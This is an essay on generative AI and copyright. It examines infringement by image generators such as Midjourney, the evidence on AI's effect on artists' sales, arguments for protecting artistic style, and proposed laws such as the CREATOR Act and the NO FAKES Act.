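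Proof of access means less when a developer has copied billions of pictures. In an ordinary case, such proof helps a judge tell copying from coincidence, because most composers have not heard most obscure songs. But if a model has trained on nearly every picture of a fox on the internet, a new fox it generates will resemble some of them by chance, and the copyright owner of each of those pictures could prove access. The Ninth Circuit noted a milder version of this problem in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin*, observing that access means less now that so much is available online.

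Judges should therefore ask for evidence that the particular work influenced the output. Details such as Steinberg's misdrawn shadows would be enough, as would the combination of a torn ear, a striped scarf and a brass key. It could also help to test a similar model whose training ended before the books appeared. If that model produces the same fox about as often, the likeness is probably a coincidence. Researchers already test for memorised text in much this way. A developer with access to older models could run the test more easily than an illustrator could, so it seems fair to expect the developer to supply the evidence.

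The user may never have seen Pim. If she hadn't, and had drawn the fox herself, she would have a complete defence. But because the model was trained on pictures of Pim, a court might still hold that her picture is copied. Composers have lost infringement cases over songs they had forgotten, though the judges in those cases believed the composers had once heard the songs.

### Who made the copy?

Midjourney argues that its users make the pictures. It calls its service a tool for their expression, notes that its terms forbid infringement, and says it can't know that a picture infringes until the copyright owner complains and explains how someone is using it. Fan art, experiments and satire may all be lawful. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* quotes McCarthy as saying that nobody has ever been guilty of infringement "before you're done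 painting". That isn't quite right, because making an unauthorised copy can infringe even if it never leaves the studio. The purpose of the copy matters mainly to fair use.

The most useful precedent for Midjourney is another part of *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings*. The Second Circuit held that when a customer pressed the button to record a programme, the customer made the recording, not the cable company whose machines stored it. The judges compared the company to a shop that lets customers use its photocopiers.

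Customers of a photocopying shop bring the book with them, though, whereas a Midjourney user types a few words and the model supplies the face, the costume and the pose. Disney and Universal say that the pictures often contain costumes, accessories and backgrounds that the prompt never mentioned. The user who typed "Superhero fight scene" and got Spider-Man did not ask for him, so it would be strange to hold that she copied him and Midjourney did not. Someone who types "Buzz Lightyear flying" has at least chosen the character, so it seems reasonable to say that both took part, and the law can hold both liable.

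A company can also be liable for infringement by its customers. In 1984 the Supreme Court protected the makers of video recorders because the machines had many lawful uses, but in 2005 it held that companies can be liable if they promote a product for infringement. In March 2026 the Court limited the liability of internet service providers for their customers' infringement. Midjourney cited that ruling in July when it asked Judge Kronstadt to reject the studios' claim that it contributes to infringement by its users. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios replied that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. The motion was still pending on 17 October 2026, according to PayAuthors.

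An internet provider is a poor comparison for Midjourney because a provider carries whatever its customers send, while Midjourney chose what to train on and built the model that draws the characters. Even if Midjourney wins this motion, the studios can still argue that the company itself made the copies.

The studios also point out that Midjourney already blocks violence and nudity, and say it could block their characters too. Such filters work better for characters than for styles. A company can refuse requests for Darth Vader and check the generated images for his helmet. It can also refuse requests that name an artist, but users can describe the style instead, for example as muted greens, grainy shadows and a patch of orange light.

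Who counts as the copier matters to ordinary users because copyright infringement doesn't require intent. If only the user counts, she is liable even when the model produces a Spider-Man she didn't ask for or copies a picture of a fox she has never seen. The company chose the training images and can test the model's outputs, so it is much better placed to prevent such copying.

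## Does imitation by AI harm artists, and should style be protected?

Greg Rutkowski is a Polish artist who paints dragons and battles. MIT Technology Review reported in September 2022 that people had put his name in about 93,000 prompts for Stable Diffusion, and according to EmoryBusiness' *AI Art* (2024) he reportedly appeared in more prompts than Picasso or Leonardo. Most of the resulting pictures probably infringed no copyright, because they shared only a style with his paintings. The count shows that many people wanted pictures like his, but not that he lost work, since few people trying out a new tool would otherwise have hired a professional painter. Imitation costs an artist money only if buyers accept it as a substitute and buy less of the artist's own work.

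### Imitating fifty authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested whether readers accept AI imitations of literary prose. The researchers chose fifty prize-winning authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. They paid 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in one author's style. The writers, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were all given twenty sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content.

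The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for each of thirty living authors, training it further on that author's complete books. Each result was in effect a literary equivalent of the Mengert model, though the researchers bought the books first.

Readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. In one task they chose the better-written passage. In another they also saw the real author's version and chose the passage closer to it in style. The 28 writers were the expert readers but never judged their own work, and 516 college graduates represented the general public.

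The researchers report odds ratios, which make the results sound more dramatic than they are. If readers pick the AI passage with probability p, the ratio compares the odds of picking it with the odds of picking the human one:

OR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) ÷ p] = [p ÷ (1 − p)]²

The expert readers' odds ratio of 8.16 for the fine-tuned model's style therefore means that p was about 0.74, so they chose the AI passage about three times as often as the human one, not eight times. The table converts all eight ratios this way.

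| Readers | Judging | Chose AI when prompted only | Chose AI when fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Style | 29% | 74% |
| Expert | Quality | 27% | 58% |
| General | Style | 51% | 80% |
| General | Quality | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning made a large difference, especially to experts. A leading AI detector flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. The median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words was $81, while the writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't include the considerable human work needed to turn raw text into a publishable novel.

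The title slightly overstates the result. The experiment compared the model with other people imitating the author, so it doesn't show that anyone would rather read the model than the author's next book. It also used passages of 450 words, which don't need a plot, although the models date from 2024 and newer ones may handle longer work better. Readers didn't know which passages were AI-generated, and knowing might have affected their choices. In an experiment that Columbia Business School describes, people valued art labelled as AI-generated 62 per cent lower than art labelled as human-made.

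### What has happened to sales

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, the world's largest site for anime- and manga-style art. The NovelAI image generator, launched in October 2022, was unusually good at such pictures. By November about 22 per cent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4 per cent of comics, because the generator could not easily keep a character looking the same in every panel. The researchers therefore used comic artists as a comparison group for illustrators. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the generator caused any gap that opened between them after its launch.

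Illustrators who didn't use AI posted 10.1 per cent fewer works relative to comic artists, and those who linked to sites where they earned money posted 14.3 per cent fewer. Viewers also bookmarked illustrations less often. Uploads don't measure income, and some artists may have posted less to keep their work away from scrapers, but that wouldn't easily explain the lost bookmarks. The declines were larger for illustrators whose main franchise attracted more AI pictures. So a good many of the artists who lost viewers were drawing somebody else's characters, which makes it awkward to cite them in support of stronger rights over imitation.

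Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large stock image marketplace that began accepting AI images in December 2022. The marketplace excluded them from some categories because of legal worries about brand names, so the study compared categories that allowed AI images with those that did not. The number of active sellers rose by 88 per cent, even though about 23 per cent of the sellers who didn't use AI left. Total sales rose by 39 per cent and the images became more varied, but sales of images made without AI fell substantially. Customers probably gained, while many photographers and illustrators lost.

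The marketplace's customers bought AI images even though they were labelled, so the Columbia experiment doesn't show that labels will protect human artists in every market. A journalist who needs a picture of a woman filling her car may not care who made it, but people who commission a picture from a particular artist often do. According to *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026), they are also buying an assurance of the artist's skill.

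In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and other works of genre fiction sold on Amazon. Books in which AI wrote more than a quarter of the text made up 20 per cent of the titles but only 12.1 per cent of sales. Their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by mid-2026.

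The researchers stress that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, but these figures are less informative than they look because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. Even if authors had kept publishing at a constant rate, the sample would have held about thirteen times as many titles by March 2026 as in the first quarter, and older books usually sell less. A better comparison uses each book's revenue up to ninety days after release. By that measure, books with no detected AI text earned less in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genres. In the eighth, fantasy and horror, which AI reached last, revenue per book rose by 35 per cent. One would expect this pattern if AI books were taking sales from human ones, but the study is observational and genres differ in many other ways.

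Surveys of artists have gloomier results. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) found that 54 per cent of 378 professional artists thought AI had reduced their income, and 80 per cent believed they were competing with it. But the researchers recruited many of the artists through one author's social networks. Nearly all the respondents disliked generative AI, and the researchers acknowledge that people with strong negative views were more likely to respond.

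The economist Christos Makridis reached a different result with American wage and employment data. Summarising the study in the Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, Makridis reports no clear short-run collapse in earnings in the artistic occupations most exposed to AI, and ambiguous results for employment. Makridis measured exposure by how many tasks a language model could help with, which is reasonable for copywriters but may miss most of the effect of image generators on illustrators.

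There is fairly good evidence that AI pictures and books take attention and sales from human ones, at least in cheap and crowded markets. None of these studies measures what an individual artist lost after people imitated her style. An illustrator who loses work to generic fantasy pictures would gain nothing from a right in her own style, and this kind of loss may be more common than loss from imitation of a particular artist.

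### Personality, labour and cost

Even if imitation costs artists a lot, it doesn't follow that anyone has wronged them. People have offered three main reasons for thinking so.

One reason to protect style is that it expresses the artist's personality. In *The Philosophy of Intellectual Property* (1988), the legal scholar Justin Hughes drew on Hegel to set out the theory that people have a claim to things in which they have expressed themselves. This theory seems to fit a style even better than a single work. A painter may produce one picture just to pay the rent, but her style develops over decades and runs through everything she makes.

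Artists form their personal styles by imitating other people's, which makes it hard to base a claim to a style on the personality it expresses. A comic-book artist who grew up copying Jack Kirby may express her own personality through figures that look a good deal like his. If expressing a personality creates a claim, she and Kirby both have one over many of the same features, and the theory provides no way to decide between them. It better supports a narrower complaint, that nobody should present a picture as Kirby's when it isn't.

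The philosopher Trystan Goetze argues instead in *AI Art is Theft* (2024) that companies that train image generators on artists' work without permission are stealing labour. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) contrasts this argument with treating the matter as a technical problem in copyright. The idea that labour creates ownership goes back to John Locke, who thought that a person who works on something unowned mixes her labour with it and makes it hers. Robert Nozick replied that someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea loses the juice and doesn't come to own the sea. An artist who puts years of work into a way of painting light has earned something, but it isn't obvious that this includes control over how everyone else paints it.

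A human imitator also benefits from the first artist's labour without paying for it, so the argument could easily restrict human artists too. Its defenders can answer that the imitator adds years of her own practice, whereas a company feeds the works themselves into a commercial product. This difference is real, but it supports paying artists whose work is used for training. It doesn't give Rutkowski a special claim to the pictures that look like his, because a model's generic pictures depend just as much on somebody's labour.

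The third reason, cost, seems to me the strongest. People have always been free to imitate living artists, but doing it well took years of practice and then days for each picture, so imitators were few and couldn't charge much less than the original artist. That freedom may do more damage when imitation costs almost nothing. A village that lets anyone fish in its lake with a rod can reasonably ban a trawler without deciding that the anglers were doing something wrong. Adobe's *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* (2026) similarly argues that AI has automated imitation at a speed and scale unlike traditional influence.

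Unlike overfishing, which depletes the fish, imitation leaves the style intact and reduces demand for the artist's work. Losing customers to a competitor is not normally a wrong. Photographers took a great deal of business from portrait painters in the nineteenth century, and people who could never have afforded a painted portrait got pictures of their families. Few people now think the photographers should have paid the painters. It matters somewhat that AI developers need artists' pictures, whereas camera makers didn't need painters' portraits, but this is again a complaint about training. Applied to style, the argument from cost depends on consequences, such as whether artists stop producing new work. The stock-image study gives mixed evidence, since human sellers left but customers had more variety to choose from.

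### Protection outside copyright

Some American artists have tried trademark law. It protects "trade dress", the look of a product or its packaging, when buyers take that look as a sign of who made it. In *Romm Art v. Simcha* (1992), a federal judge in New York applied this to the painter Itzchak Tarkay's pictures of women in cafés. The judge temporarily stopped a competitor from selling another artist's very similar pictures because customers were likely to confuse the two artists' work.

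Other judges have been reluctant to follow. In *Leigh v. Warner Bros.*, the photographer Jack Leigh sued over promotional images for the film *Midnight in the Garden of Good and Evil* that resembled his photograph of a cemetery statue on the cover of the book. A federal judge in Georgia refused to extend trademark law to Leigh's style, and the appeals court agreed that he had no trademark claim. But it revived part of his copyright claim because the studio might have copied the lighting and mood of that particular photograph.

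*Leigh* seems the better approach. If the look of paintings were trade dress, protection could last as long as people kept selling them, whereas copyright eventually ends. Trade dress also depends on confusion, and a person who types "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" knows that Rutkowski didn't paint the result, though someone who later buys it as a print may not.

Singers have had more success in court against imitation. Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial. When her agent refused, the agency hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that advertisers who deliberately imitate a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product can be liable under California law, even though Ford had permission to use the song. Tom Waits, who refused to make commercials,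 sued after Frito-Lay advertised crisps with an imitation of his growl. The defendants argued that they had imitated only his style, which anyone may do, and not his voice, but Waits won more than $2 million.

These cases don't transfer easily to painters, because federal copyright law overrides state laws that create rights equivalent to copyright. The judges in *Midler* avoided this problem by reasoning that a voice is not fixed and can't be copyrighted, but a painter's style exists only in fixed works. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1*, released on 31 July 2024, notes that a federal court in Michigan rejected a claim by the band the Romantics over its "distinctive sound" in a video game, because the sound was that of a copyrighted song.

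The Office also cites decisions that treat an athlete's style of play or a performer's manner as part of that person's identity, and one from New York that reaches the opposite conclusion. Advertisers in these cases were usually trying to make the audience think of a particular person. A picture in muted greens with a patch of orange light brings the artist to mind only for people who already know the artist.

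False claims of authorship are easier to deal with. An anonymous artist told the Copyright Office that on 29 November 2023 the top Google result for Kelly McKernan, one of the artists suing Stability AI, was an AI imitation of McKernan's work. Geddes (2026) argues that such imitations make it hard for artists to control their personal brands and for buyers to find authentic work. In a separate abstract, Geddes distinguishes an artist's wish to disown pictures she didn't make from her wish for credit when someone trains on her work, and suggests using trademark law for the first. Trademark law would be less useful for getting credit, since the Supreme Court held in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003) that uncredited copying of a work's content is generally not a trademark matter.

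### What legislators could do

The U.S. Copyright Office took complaints about imitation seriously but recommended no new right in style. It reasoned that a style is hard to define apart from particular works, that later artists need to build on it, and that existing laws may already deal with unfair or deceptive copying. It said it might reconsider if those laws prove inadequate. It did recommend a federal right against digital replicas, which are realistic AI copies of a person's voice or appearance.

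Congress has been considering a right of that kind in the NO FAKES Act. The bill would cover a person's voice and visual likeness (Manatt, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*), so it would help Midler more than Mengert. A Senate committee advanced it in June 2026 (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026), and lawmakers were still debating it on 21 November (Galindo, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*, 2026).

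A different bill does cover style. Adobe, which sells Photoshop and its own image generator, proposed a federal "anti-impersonation right" in July 2023 (Axios' *Adobe proposes anti-impersonation law* (2023)). In June 2026, members of both parties introduced a version with Adobe's support. Adobe's chief legal officer told Axios that the bill aims to separate inspiration from impersonation (*Bipartisan members introduce new bill to protect creators from AI style theft* (2026)).

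The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATOR Act* (2026) would give visual artists a right against "stylistic impersonation", which has several elements:

- Somebody must have made the picture wholly or materially with AI, and intended it to imitate the visual characteristics that the public associates with a particular artist.
- The picture must reproduce a combination of those characteristics.
- It must also be likely either to mislead a reasonable viewer about its source or approval, or to affect the market for the artist's work.

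Only people who knowingly sell or distribute such pictures, or who market a tool built to make them, would be liable. Damages could reach $150,000 per work. The right would last for the artist's life and up to fifty years afterwards. It would not cover genres, common styles, film or writing, so it would not protect the novelists in the fine-tuning experiment.

The bill might not help Hollie Mengert much either. She would have to show that the public associates the look with her, although much of it appeared in pictures owned by Disney and other clients. Ogbogu Kalu named the model after her, which is good evidence of intent. But he gave it away, and the bill's rule about tools applies to those marketed "for commercial distribution". She also couldn't sue him solely for training on her pictures, because the bill rules out such suits. Her best claim would be against someone who knowingly sold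 pictures made with the model.

The bill also protects companies that offer general-purpose image generators, making them liable only if they had both configured a system to imitate a specific artist and expressly advertised that it could. This limit on liability suits Adobe. Fortune's *Adobe wants victims of genAI impersonation to sue the impersonator* (2023) reported that an Adobe executive thought the company's generator was less prone to imitating styles because it had trained on licensed and public-domain pictures. Adobe's commercial interest doesn't make its proposal wrong, but it is a reason to look carefully at who would escape liability.

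An artist could also sell a right in her style outright. The Copyright Office opposed allowing such sales for digital replica rights, because people early in their careers may sign away control of their own identity. Similarly, a client could make a young illustrator transfer the right in her style as a condition of her first job, then use AI to produce pictures in that style without hiring her again.

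Paying artists is an alternative to giving them a right to refuse. *Generative AI and Artists* (2024) found that people preferred AI images whose prompts included an artist's name and were willing to pay more for them. It proposes paying artists after the fact, since their names add measurable value. That would have suited Rutkowski in 2022, but users could avoid the charge by describing his style instead of naming him, and artists whose names nobody types would get nothing.

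Paying for training would reach more people but give each of them very little. Suppose a company with Midjourney's reported income of $300 million a year put a tenth of it into a fund for the owners of two billion training images:

$30,000,000 ÷ 2,000,000,000 = $0.015 per image

An illustrator with a thousand pictures in the collection would receive $15 a year. A fund could pay more for some pictures than for others, but someone would then have to decide which pictures mattered more.

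Artists can also try to protect themselves. *Studying Comics at Scale with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Glaze adds small changes to a picture to disguise its style from image generators, and that Nightshade makes scraped pictures harmful to the models trained on them. Robert Hönig and colleagues showed in 2024 that simple methods such as upscaling the picture could defeat Glaze and similar tools, so they can hinder a determined imitator but do not reliably stop one.

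### A right against machines only

The CREATOR Act expressly exempts general artistic influence and independent human authorship. That exemption can be defended without claiming, as many people would, that machines don't really learn. Even if an image generator learned Rutkowski's style exactly as an art student does, it would still produce far more imitations than any student could, and legislators can regulate it for that reason alone. Similarly, governments could justify levies on copying equipment because the machines had made copying so much easier, without a theory of how photocopying a page differs from writing it out by hand.

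This justification answers the objection that a right in style would stop young illustrators from learning, but it creates other problems. Many artists use AI for part of their work, and the bill covers any picture made "in material part" with it. An illustrator whose style resembles Rutkowski's might have to prove that she wasn't targeting him, or that she painted the picture by hand. Some artists in the survey by Jiang and colleagues already record themselves working because they fear false accusations of using AI. A right that applied only to AI would give their competitors a financial reason to make such accusations, although the bill penalises people who knowingly send false notices.

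The bill also doesn't match its justification. If the trouble with AI imitation is its quantity, the law should focus on the companies that make it possible, but the bill mostly exempts them and has judges consider one picture at a time. A single imitation of Rutkowski will hardly ever affect his market, even if 93,000 of them together do. A levy on image generators or a duty to refuse prompts that name living artists would fit the argument better.

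Someone who gives up the claim that machines learn differently also has to rely on evidence of harm. If AI imitation did little harm to named artists, or benefited the public much more than it harmed those artists, the case for a right that applies only to machines would largely disappear. Nobody has yet measured that harm. The case for stopping people from selling imitations under an artist's name is much stronger, because such sales are deceptive, and it applies equally to imitations painted by hand.
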